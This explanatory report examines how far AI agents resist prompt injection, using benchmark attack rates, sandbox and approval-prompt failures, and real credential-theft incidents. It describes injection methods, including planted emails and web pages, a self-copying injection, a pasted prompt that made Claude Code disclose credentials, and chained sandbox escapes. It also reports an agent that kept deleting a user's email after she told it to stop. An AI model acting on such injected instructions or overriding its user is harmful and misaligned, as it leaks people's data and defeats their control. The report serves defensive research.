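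Wizwand's May 2026 leaderboard page, *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, lists attack success rates of 29.6% against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.7% against Claude Opus 4.6. Both are older models, so the comparison shows little about Gemini 4.

OpenAI's smaller models are weaker than Astra at resisting indirect injection. GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% against indirect attacks and 99.99% against direct ones, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The 97.13% comes from an analysis of OpenAI's system card by the blog CellCog. OpenAI presents the result in a chart in an appendix dated 22 September, and mentions only "substantial improvements" in the accompanying text. If CellCog's figure is right, 2.87% of indirect attacks succeed against GPT-6 Sol, about a quarter fewer than against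 GPT-5.6 Sol but 14 times as many as against Astra.

The two GPT-6 models also differed in another test in the same card. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and let them find a message board with instructions to do things like disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the board's instructions in 52% of runs, GPT-6 Sol in 11% and Astra in none. Dots run on Astra, so neither of GPT-6 Sol's results applies to them. But an operator that switched to a cheaper model could make its users' agents much easier to hijack, and Maria might not notice.

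Newer models aren't always safer. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 against prompt injection in several settings, although additional safeguards closed the gap.

The type of task matters as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts on Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. For Opus 4.8 in a programming environment, VentureBeat reports that single attempts by an adaptive attacker succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with safeguards. TechFeed gives 0.5% for single attempts on the same model, from the benchmark of saved attacks. A company or its critics could truthfully quote whichever figure suited them.

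### What zero successes show

OpenAI tested Dots on the task that worries Maria most, reading mail from strangers. An automated attacker wrote emails that tried to get an agent to disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. It had the agent's rules about asking for confirmation and descriptions of the agent's tools. In each of 100 runs, the agent received 500 emails, 166 of them malicious. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In a further test, the attacker revised a single email after each failure, and none of its 2,638 attempts succeeded.

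In a public challenge with a similar outcome, people sent about 6,000 messages to a mail assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 to get it to reveal a secret, and none succeeded (Willison, 2026). The volume of mail got the assistant's Google account suspended. The assistant's standing instructions told it never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email, so its defence was partly a written rule of the kind attackers try to override. Willison thinks the companies' training is working, but he still wouldn't use such an assistant where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

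If *n* independent attempts all fail, a statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true success rate at about 3 divided by *n*, with 95% confidence. The limit is 0.05% for 6,000 attempts and 0.018%, or 1 in 5,500, for 16,600. These rates would be excellent for one person, but across 10 million agents that each met one such email, 0.018% would still mean 1,800 hijackings.

The limit is weaker because the attempts weren't really independent. One attacking program wrote all 16,600 emails, in only 100 runs. Applied to runs instead of emails, the rule gives a limit of 3 in 100, so up to 3% of mailboxes that receive 166 such emails could still see a successful attack. The rule also covers only the kinds of attack that the program writes.

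OpenAI's human testers, who impersonated coworkers and posed as shops or other agents, found weaknesses that these automated tests had missed. Dots resisted hidden instructions and malicious attachments and generally didn't send data to outside domains, but at first they handled some sensitive disclosures badly and didn't always ask for confirmation when they should have. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules, and the changes worked in the scenarios it retested.

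It released Dots while still working on known vulnerabilities. Exploiting them usually took a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques across several applications, and the attacks were often hard to reproduce. That is a reasonable argument that mass fraud through these flaws is unlikely, but it is less reassuring for someone with a patient enemy. A user who tells an agent to handle everything without asking has already given the permissive instructions that some of these attacks need.

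### A hundred attempts

Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 5–6% of the time with 100 adaptive attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 100 attempts with probability 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or 9.5%, which is higher than the rate Anthropic found.

That seems odd, because attackers who learn from their failures should do better than ones who make independent attempts. Rounding may explain part of the gap. If "about 0.1%" stands for 0.056%, independent attempts give 5.5%, which matches.

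A more general explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose 3 scenarios in 40 have a weakness, and each attempt on one of those succeeds 1 time in 75. The other 37 are completely secure. The average success rate for a single attempt is 3/40 × 1/75, or 0.1%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker has succeeded in about 74% of the weak scenarios and none of the others, or 5.5% overall. Further attempts would bring the overall rate closer to 7.5% but never above it.

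The same pattern appears for other models, and for some, rounding is far too small to explain it. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | 38% after 10; 99% after 100 |
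| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% after 200 |
| Opus 4.7, older Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% after 100 |
| Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% after 15 |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% after 15 |

This is fairly good news for the companies, since it suggests that part of what an agent does is secure against everything these attackers tried. But the published averages are a poor guide to any one person's risk, because that risk depends on which scenarios the person's own use resembles. If Maria mostly uses her agent in ways that belong to the 37 secure scenarios, her risk is far below 0.1%. If she often uses it in one of the other three, an attacker with 100 attempts will probably succeed.

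Safeguards help less against persistent attackers than the single-attempt figures suggest. Attackers who made 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 at the screen succeeded at least once 57.1% of the time with safeguards on, compared with 78.6% without them. An operator could reduce the risk much further by detecting and blocking a sender after ten failures, but only if the attacker had to practise on the operator's own service rather than on a copy elsewhere.

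### One attack on ten million agents

A fraudster who writes to everyone doesn't need 100 attempts per person. If 10 million agents each meet one attack that succeeds 0.1% of the time, about 10,000 of them are hijacked. At Astra's 0.21%, it would be 21,000. These figures are illustrative, because specialists wrote the attacks behind the rates and spam filters would stop many of the emails first. But at a rate of 0.1%, Maria has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a victim while the company can expect thousands of victims, so they can reasonably disagree about the same number.

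The average also doesn't show how the successes are spread over the messages. Suppose 1,000 different malicious emails have an average success rate of 0.1%. Each might work on one agent in 1,000, or one might work on every agent and the other 999 on none. In both cases, a benchmark would show 0.1%, and a fraudster who picked an email at random for each of the 10 million agents would hijack about 10,000.

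An average success rate of one in 1,000 could mean that every attack email works one time in 1,000, or that one email in 1,000 always works. A fraudster who practises on his own agent gains nothing in the first case. In the second, he finds the working email within 1,000 tries and can then hijack every agent he reaches until the operator blocks it. Real models fall somewhere in between, so the success rate of the best known attack is at least as important to an operator as the average, which is what system cards mostly report.

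The success rate of the best attack also affects whether an attack can spread by itself. Cross describes an account of tests in simulated environments, in which OpenAI's red team found planted instructions that made an agent copy them into its own email replies and files, where other agents could read them. Such a message keeps spreading only if each hijacked agent hijacks more than one other on average. At a 0.1% success rate, each would have to reach more than 1,000 other agents, which few people's agents would do before somebody noticed. At 5%, reaching 21 would be enough, and at nearly 100%, reaching two would be.

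### When the user delivers the attack

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, an email tricked an employee into having Claude Code disclose cloud credentials. The email looked like a colleague's ordinary request, and its instructions read like a routine set-up task. The instructions succeeded in 24 of 25 runs.

The 96% is the success rate of one text after it had fooled one person. It doesn't show how many employees would have fallen for the email, and a different text might have done worse. Still, the gap between 96% and the 0.1% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.7 is too large to be explained by wording alone, and reflects that the benchmark and the exercise measured different things.

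In tests of indirect injection, the user's request is honest and the attack is in an email or on a web page, so a model does well if it sticks to what the user asked for. Here the user had asked for the harmful step, so a model that stuck perfectly to the request would have failed every time. Tests of direct injection don't cover the case either. In those, the user is the attacker, and the model passes if it keeps to the developer's rules when the user tries to override them. The employee wasn't trying to override anything, and sending a file somewhere is an everyday request from developers. GPT-6 Sol's 99.99% on direct attacks would therefore be no reason to expect it to do better.

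Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same thing. That may be true, but it is a weak defence of the agent, because a contractor would probably run the task once, for one client, while an agent will run it for every user who pastes the text. People already copy instructions for AI tools from forums and from each other, and Maria could easily paste in a "great prompt for sorting your tax documents" that a stranger wrote.

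When staff later discussed the exercise on Slack, the company's chat service, they posted the instructions that had worked. Somebody pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack, which meant that agents might read the red team's findings too. Staff added a marked string to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the instructions.

### What would settle the question

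How rare hijacking must be depends on the user. Under the invented figures in the case for waiting, Maria's agent was worth having if the chance of a leak stayed below 2.5% a year. If each attack has an independent 0.1% chance of success, her risk reaches 2.5% after about 25 attacks a year. At 0.018%, the upper limit for the emails to Dots, it would take nearly 140 attacks. Red teams can keep lowering the success rate, but they can't tell her how many attacks of that quality she will face.

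They could do much more to settle whether the low rates are real. The most useful test would target a complete product with its normal settings and all its defences on. Several skilled teams would each have a few months, their own copies to practise on and a large payment for success. The teams would be allowed to trick the user, with ordinary people reading the emails and answering the approval prompts. An attack would count only if a marked secret reached an outside server or a payment went through. Whoever ran the test would publish the number of attempts and the results for each scenario, including the success rate of the best single attack.

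The companies would have strong evidence that hijacking is rare even for determined attackers if red teams with 1,000 attempts got little further than teams with 100, and if new teams found the same after every change of model. But if each new team found a reliable way to hijack the agent within weeks, the researchers who want limits outside the model would be right not to rely on a low average success rate.

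It would be much easier to show that hijacking isn't rare than to show that it is. One message that works on most copies of an agent would be enough. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in a million succeeds would take about 3 million independent attempts without a single success, and attackers could still invent an attack that those attempts hadn't covered.

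## Do isolation and user approval hold under attack?

Red teams can't rule out that some message will hijack Maria's agent, so her safety also depends on what the agent can do afterwards. Isolation is supposed to limit what it can reach, and approval prompts are supposed to let her accept or reject risky actions. In the second half of 2026, isolation on real products mostly kept attackers away from other users and the rest of the computer, but was much worse at preventing data leaks. The attacks usually got past approval without triggering a prompt.

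### One web page and a user's whole machine

On 20 November 2026, the security firm NebuSec published an attack that got through Muse's defences, including Sentinel, which is meant to check everything on its way out. The Hacker News reports that this was a laboratory demonstration and that no real users were attacked.

Once Muse opened a malicious web page, the page could send the user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server without an approval prompt. The attacker could also alter the memories to influence what the agent did in later sessions.

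The researchers then combined a flaw in Muse's built-in browser with one in the Linux kernel of the user's cloud machine. This gave them full control of the machine, including the credential store, the saved files and Sentinel.

Sheasha describes a machine with two parts, one for the agent and one for Sentinel and the credentials. The two share a kernel, so a single flaw that gives an attacker control of the kernel could let the attacker bypass the isolation between them.

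The isolation around the whole virtual machine doesn't depend on that kernel, and the researchers didn't break through it to the shared server underneath or to any other user's machine. This doesn't prove that nobody could, but they had a financial incentive to try. Meta's top bounty, for an escape from the virtual machine, is more than twice the $130,000 maximum for a prompt injection that affects one user.

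NebuSec says each of Muse's controls worked as designed and the attack still succeeded. That is an odd way to describe a kernel flaw, but it may fit the theft of the conversations. A strict version of the rule Vellum describes, which requires approval once the agent has read untrusted content, should have prompted the user. Either the rule had an exception for this case, or the data left by a route the rule didn't cover.

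According to NebuSec, the Muse team fixed all the flaws before the firm published them. When The Hacker News reported the research on 21 November, Meta had not publicly confirmed the fixes or commented on the research. NebuSec's account does not establish whether anyone accessed users' data before the fixes.

In September, a bounty researcher reported another way into a user's machine. Meta initially rated the flaw "SEV-2", its third-highest severity level, according to Reuters.

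### The wall between users

The virtual machine isolation that stopped NebuSec had needed urgent repairs less than three months earlier. Koebler reports that several of the flaws Meta found before Muse's launch were in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. At least one was related to a 16-year-old KVM flaw that had come to light in July. Someone who escapes from a virtual machine may be able to interfere with the server that runs it or with other users' virtual machines. An internal post described "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes", and the problem was serious enough to reach Mark Zuckerberg.

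Besides fixing the flaws, staff reduced the parts of Meta's systems that agents could reach and restricted which network addresses the underlying servers could contact. These limits are useful because they should still apply if someone finds another way to escape.

An attacker who had both a web page like NebuSec's and a working escape might have moved from one user's agent to many others. There is no public evidence that anyone did this.

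The Muse flaws also complicate Anthropic's advice to be wary of custom isolation components. Anthropic bases this advice on its own products, where it says standard isolation software has held up while parts it built itself have failed. The advice is sensible, but the Linux kernel and KVM are about as standard as isolation software gets, and both had flaws that mattered for Muse.

### An approved destination

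One of the custom parts that failed was in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine contains only the folders the user chose to share, and it can contact only approved internet addresses. Anthropic's service has to be one of these, because Cowork can't work without it.

An outsider showed Anthropic that a malicious file in a shared folder could make Claude upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly", but the data still got out because the destination was on the approved list used by the software guarding the network connection.

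This is another confused deputy problem. The check verified the address the files were going to but not whose account would receive them. Anthropic now regards approving an address as permitting everything that can be done there. Its fix accepts only requests that carry a token from the user's own session. This new check has to run on the user's machine because a request from Cowork looks like any other customer's by the time it reaches Anthropic's servers.

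Isolation did limit the loss to files in the shared folder. The attacker could not get files elsewhere on the computer, and the user's credentials never enter the virtual machine. Maria would lose little if she gave Cowork a folder of shoe receipts, but a folder of tax letters would contain what the dishonest seller wanted. Cowork can open a folder as read-only, which protects files from damage but not from theft.

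Data can leave other products by a similar route. *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security firm Darktrace used stolen keys to steer Claude Code in a laboratory and extracted a one-gigabyte file through Anthropic's service. A company whose staff use Claude can hardly block that service, and traffic to it looks routine.

Isolation can also make attacks harder to notice. Corporate security teams asked Anthropic why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork, and Anthropic explained that the isolation used to contain Claude also blocked the software. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

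### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI has tried to block every route for stealing data from users who need more protection. Its optional Lockdown Mode, introduced in June 2026, "deterministically disables" tools that an attacker could use to take data out, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. Ordinary software enforces the limits, so they apply even if an attacker has fooled the model.

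The setting makes the assistant much less useful. It restricts browsing to stored copies of web pages and turns off file downloads, deep research and agent mode, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*. On personal accounts, it also disables the shopping agent, so Maria would have to order her shoes herself. She can switch the setting off for a single chat, which is convenient but means she loses its protection there if she gets impatient with the restrictions.

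The security firm Check Point found a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT can show a preview of a web page inside a conversation, and a flaw in how these previews handled pop-up windows let their content escape the sandbox. An attacker could use this to steal chats, show fake messages or deliver malware, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). In the desktop app, stealing chats required no click from the user. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, the sandbox would normally have asked for approval before contacting an outside site, so the attack bypassed the approval prompt as well as the sandbox. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, about seven weeks before the news reports.

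As in Cowork, data escaped through a feature that the designers hadn't treated as a way out. But Cowork's network check worked as Anthropic had specified, whereas the preview's sandbox had overly broad permissions, which is a more ordinary mistake. OpenAI hadn't promised complete protection either, and its help page warns that data may still escape through "unforeseen combinations of capabilities".

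Lockdown Mode still prevented some harm, because an attacker who got past it had no active agent to send email or buy things with. But in October another firm, Parameter Labs, showed that a different flaw in the same preview feature let an attacker take over the whole account if the victim opened a shared chat and clicked once, which makes that protection less reassuring.

### Which barriers held

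| Case | What failed | What an attacker could reach | What held |
|---|---|---|---|
| NebuSec's attack on Muse | The control on outgoing data, then the wall inside the user's machine | The user's chats, memories, files and credentials | The wall around the virtual machine |
| Muse before launch | The wall around the virtual machine | Meta's internal databases, through at least one flaw | Meta found and repaired the flaws before customers arrived |
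| Claude Cowork | The control on outgoing data | Files in the shared folder | The virtual machine, which protected other files and stored credentials |
| ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode | The control on outgoing data | Chats | The block on agent mode |

The controls on outgoing data failed in three of the four cases, including the only two where the product was designed mainly to stop leaks at that point. This is probably because these controls have to distinguish legitimate traffic from harmful traffic, since an agent that can't send anything is of little use. Isolating two users' machines from each other is simpler, because an agent has no legitimate reason to cross between them.

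Four cases are too few to show how often each kind of barrier fails, especially since researchers publish the attacks that work. But they do show that the strongest barrier, the isolation around Maria's virtual machine, mainly protects Meta and its other users if hers is compromised. Everything she has given Muse is inside that boundary, so the isolation doesn't protect it from an attacker who is also inside. A malicious page could also attack thousands of users one at a time, as their agents opened it, without crossing from one machine to another.

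### What a 93% approval rate means

Approval prompts also depend on isolation. Sentinel decides when to ask Maria for approval, so an attacker who controls Sentinel can presumably avoid asking her. Approval offers even less protection when the model is only instructed to ask for it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting her email anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

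Even when the prompt does appear, users may approve it without reading it. The best-known evidence for this is Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of what Claude asks to do is harmless and should be approved.

Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful. A careful user might refuse all 10, along with 60 harmless ones that seemed unnecessary. A careless user might refuse 70 at random and so approve about nine of the harmful ones. Both would approve 93% of requests. To tell them apart, Anthropic would have to know which requests were harmful.

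Anthropic also says that users pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them, and that this problem appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt Claude more often while it is working. Some of them seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble, which may be a better use of their time. Watching for trouble wouldn't help Maria, whose agent works while she does something else.

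The sandbox that cut Claude Code's prompts by 84% is a more promising approach because it removes questions that don't need a person. If one request in 100 is harmful and the sandbox removes only prompts for harmless requests, one in 16 of the remaining prompts is for a harmful request, which makes each much more worth reading. Anthropic gives no figures on whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully.

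Claude Code's sandbox also allows exceptions, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can cause one. The first version of Anthropic's Cowork allowed none, because office workers can't be expected to judge technical commands. Anthropic advises developers to match the strength of isolation to the user's ability to supervise. By that standard, a personal agent for the general public needs stronger isolation than a programmer's tool, although it usually has access to more of its owner's accounts and data.

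### Do people notice harmful requests?

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests in simulated tasks involving email, documents and purchases. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

Many of the harmful requests looked innocent on their own. In one example, a user wants to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't tell from the approval prompt that anything is wrong.

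The volunteers saw one of four kinds of prompt, with 20 people in each group:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
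| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With an ordinary prompt, people approved more than half of the harmful requests. If they behaved the same way when only one request in 100 was harmful, they would approve about 91% of all requests. People could therefore miss most attacks and still have an approval rate close to Anthropic's 93%.

Better prompts seem to help, though mostly by giving people more information. The summary's advantage over the full log could be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. The summary also did no better than the log when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. People took twice as long over each decision as with the ordinary prompt, which would be a nuisance for anyone who gets 20 prompts a day.

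Real users might do better than these volunteers because they know what they asked for and have something to lose. They might also do worse, because half of the requests in the study were harmful and the volunteers knew that their job was to judge them. Maria might see one harmful request after months of harmless ones, when she is in a hurry. The study lasted about 20 minutes, so it can't measure that kind of fatigue.

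The records behind the summaries may be more useful to software than to people. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it blocked suspicious actions itself, harmful effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, with a small loss of legitimate work. But the monitor needs a clear statement of what the user has forbidden, which few people give their assistant.

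### Asking less often

If people tire of prompts, showing fewer might make them more careful. Yan tested this with 113 people without a software background, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. No attacker was involved, but participants had to notice actions that shouldn't happen, as users must during an attack.

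Some participants approved every action themselves, and some let a reviewing model decide. Others set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but people who used them blocked a smaller share of unwanted actions. Yan's figures imply that about 60% of these actions went through under standing rules, compared with roughly 40% under individual approval and 46% with the reviewing model. The size of the gap between standing rules and individual approval is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 8 to 32 percentage points.

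Few of the unwanted actions went through because a standing rule allowed them. Of the 148 that went through, 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and someone approved the other 133 when asked. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the study can't show why people with standing rules approved more. Perhaps setting the rules made them more trusting of later requests.

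Another design, ConLeash, lets one approval cover later actions within set bounds, and the agent has to ask again if it goes beyond them. The 2026 paper *Options, Not Clicks* presents ConLeash and includes a user study. The study had only 16 participants, 13 of whom used AI agents at least weekly, so it gives an operator little evidence of how ten million ordinary users would behave.

Interviews and a survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that how closely people watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how tired or busy they are. They also care whether they can undo an action and whether it matches what they wanted, which can differ from what they permitted. A sensible design would therefore let the agent label Maria's mail without asking, since she can easily reverse that, and ask her only before making payments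 or messaging new recipients.

Companies disagree about how often an agent should ask for the user's approval. NVIDIA recommends requiring approval each time an action would break isolation, and says that one approval isn't adequate for many later uses. Matt Robb's "always allow" setting led Muse to give out his address, which supports NVIDIA's view. Microsoft prefers limits outside the agent's reach and permissions that expire with each task, arguing that the platform with the most approval prompts isn't the safest.

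The two recommendations can work together if isolation allows most ordinary work, because exceptions are then rare enough for the agent to ask the user about each one. This is easier for a programming agent that works in one folder than for Maria's agent, which needs access to the open web, her mailbox and a shop to buy one pair of shoes. For her, a limit on spending or recipients is likely to be more reliable than another approval prompt, since it works even when she isn't paying attention.

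### Tests that could settle it

A better test of isolation would assume the agent is already hijacked. Independent teams would start with control of an agent in a current product and try to reach the credentials, send a marked file to an outside server and enter another test user's machine. The operator would publish how long each attack took and how many teams failed. If skilled teams regularly got data out within days but none reached another user's machine in months, that would confirm the pattern in the four cases. Meta could start by confirming that it has repaired the flaws NebuSec found and letting outsiders repeat the attack.

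Researchers need to know how people respond to approval requests after months of ordinary use. Operators could recruit volunteers who agree to receive occasional fake requests among their real ones, much as employers send staff fake phishing emails. Approving a fake request would have no effect, and the operators would record how many people refused. They could also vary how often the agent asked and what its prompts showed, to find out whether people judge requests more accurately when asked less often.

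To confirm a difference like the one between Hossain and colleagues' log and their summary, such a study would need roughly 460 independent decisions about harmful requests for each kind of prompt, nearly four times as many as in the original study. It would need more if each person made several decisions. A company with 10 million users could collect that many far more easily than a university laboratory could.

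## How much harm has reached real users?

NebuSec attacked Muse in a laboratory, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved requests in a simulation, so neither result harmed a real user. Since August 2025, criminals have several times stolen access that people and companies had given to AI services. In nearly all the well-documented cases, they took stored credentials without having to manipulate a model. Nobody seems to have published a figure for how much owners have lost to hijacked personal agents.

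### Four kinds of evidence

Claims about harm draw on four kinds of evidence, and none of them proves the next.

| Evidence | What it can show | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | An attack works in the set-up tested | EchoLeak; NebuSec's attack on Muse |
| Attempt in the wild | Somebody is trying it on strangers | Instructions planted on public web pages; ClawHavoc's skills |
| Confirmed compromise | An attacker got access or data from a real victim | The Drift, OpenClaw, Cline and Vercel cases below |
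| Measured loss | What the victims lost, in money or otherwise | No published total for personal agents |

News reports often place a case further down this table than the evidence supports. In early 2026, Google searched an archive of public web pages for planted instructions and found some. AI News (2026) reported that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", but Google had counted only the pages and not how many agents followed the instructions.

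### Four thefts of lent authority

The largest case involved Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Many had connected it to their customer records at Salesforce, so Drift's owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for those accounts. Salesloft confirmed that intruders entered its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte. The intruders used the tokens in August to copy customers' data.

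Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations, but this is not a count of confirmed thefts. According to the cloud security firm Wiz, the attackers also opened a small number of Google mailboxes whose owners had connected them to Drift's email feature. Those owners were in much the same position as Maria, who has also given an AI service a token for her mail.

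The Vercel breach of April 2026 followed a similar route. Vercel hosts websites and applications for software developers, and someone there had connected a work account to an AI office product made by Context.ai. In February, a Context.ai employee downloaded Roblox cheating scripts that contained a stealer, according to Securonix (2026). Context.ai blocked an intruder from its cloud systems in March but didn't notice that OAuth tokens had also been stolen.

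The attackers used one of those tokens to get into Vercel's Google accounts. From there they reached its internal systems and customers' environment variables, settings where developers often keep keys. The security company Trend Micro says the number of affected customer projects is undisclosed but reportedly limited. Vercel later found a few more affected accounts, and some compromised accounts that seemed unrelated to its own systems (VPN Central's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets*).

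The theft of OpenClaw files in early 2026 is the only one of the four that clearly involved a personal agent, and the published evidence covers one infected computer. Hudson Rock, which sells information about stealer infections, called it a "significant milestone". The stolen files included the device's private key and the agent's memory, which probably held daily logs, calendar events and private messages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim's Digital Life*. Hudson Rock had its own AI system work out how a thief could use these files to take over the victim's digital identity, but this doesn't show that the thief did any of it.

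The malware swept up files with sensitive extensions rather than looking for OpenClaw, SC Media reports, although Hudson Rock expects criminals to write dedicated tools for agents' files soon. OECD's *Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data* (2026), an incident monitor's AI-generated summary, nevertheless states that malware "has targeted OpenClaw" and that the breach exposes "users". Counting entries in such a database would give this case the same weight as Drift.

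The one case in which attackers may have hijacked a model involved Cline, which makes an AI programming tool. The company used an agent running on Claude that could run commands and sorted bug reports, which anyone could file. Cline's *Post-mortem* says that instructions planted in a report could have led, through a second weakness, to the credentials that Cline used to publish its software. The researcher Adnan Khan reported this on 1 January 2026, but Cline acted only when he made it public on 9 February. It removed the agent within half an hour but then cancelled the wrong token.

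Eight days later, somebody used the surviving token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw. According to the post-mortem, Khan found signs of compromise in the release process, but the token's theft isn't linked there to a particular injected report. It therefore seems likely that the agent was hijacked, but this hasn't been confirmed. The agent also belonged to the company and wasn't anyone's personal assistant.

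The altered version was available for about eight hours. The security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Probably fewer than 4,000 people were affected, because automated systems also download such packages. Cline has an interest in calling the impact low, but its main evidence is good, since outsiders can check that the program itself was identical to the previous release. Whoever held the token could have shipped data-stealing malware instead.

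| Case | What attackers took | Known extent | Did they hijack a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, August 2025 | OAuth tokens, then customer records and some mail | Over 700 organisations potentially affected | No |
| OpenClaw, early 2026 | Keys, settings and memory files | One computer | No |
| Cline, February 2026 | A token for publishing software | About 4,000 downloads | Probably, to get the token |
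| Vercel, April 2026 | OAuth tokens, then customers' settings | Undisclosed | No |

Token theft has continued. In June 2026 attackers took OAuth tokens from the market intelligence firm Klue and used them to steal sales and customer data from several of its clients, including the security companies Huntress and Recorded Future, according to Check Point Research's *Threat Intelligence News* (2026).

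The confirmed cases so far support using short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens more directly than they support better training against prompt injection. But these four cases were chosen because they are well documented, and token theft tends to leave clearer traces than prompt injection, so they can't show what share of all attacks each accounts for.

### The shared Muse chats

Private information can also get out without an attacker. Muse let users share a conversation through a link that worked for anyone who had it. In October 2026 the security firm Claroc found more than 6,800 such links in records that outsiders could search.

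The links contained random strings too long to guess, as TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) explains. But Muse put the string and the chat's title in the part of the address that names the server. A browser must look up that name before opening the page, and some companies record such lookups and sell access to the records. Opening a link could therefore allow others to find it.

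Claroc opened a few hundred of the pages. Most were unremarkable, but some held a small-business owner's loan application, a property investor's mortgages and income, or notes for a confidential recruitment call. Although Claroc opened only a few hundred, one summary of the story said that researchers had "accessed 6,800 shared conversations" (Washenko (2026), in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*). The pages Claroc opened can't be used to reliably estimate how many of the others were sensitive. The titles often revealed the subject, so researchers may have opened the most promising pages first, which would have raised the share of sensitive pages they found.

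Claroc reported the flaw to Meta on 8 October, and Meta suspended sharing on 20 October. Claroc then retried 40 pages, and none opened. But the titles remain in the lookup records, and a title alone can reveal that someone is applying for a loan (Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026)). Claroc found no evidence of misuse but couldn't tell whether anyone else had discovered the links. In the table of evidence, this counts as a confirmed exposure but not a confirmed compromise. No defence against hijacking would have prevented the exposure, because the agent did what its users asked.

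### Counting attempts

The most careful count of planted instructions on the web is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), by academic researchers with no security product in the study to promote. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for about 4,000 known phrasings, then checked the matches, partly by hand, because tutorials and news stories quote the same phrases. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two other sources, which they searched specifically for injections, raised the total to 15,387 but can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

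Few of these resembled an attack on Maria. Site operators wrote 81% of the injections in the archive, often to identify AI visitors or keep them from using the content. The most common type was an instruction for the model to return random numbers. Only 1.8% came from comments and other contributions by ordinary visitors, the route a dishonest reviewer would use.

The researchers also asked 13 models to summarise web pages containing such instructions. Smaller models obeyed up to 8% of the time when they received plain text, and the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved. Obeying usually just spoiled the summary, since the test involved no mailbox or payment card.

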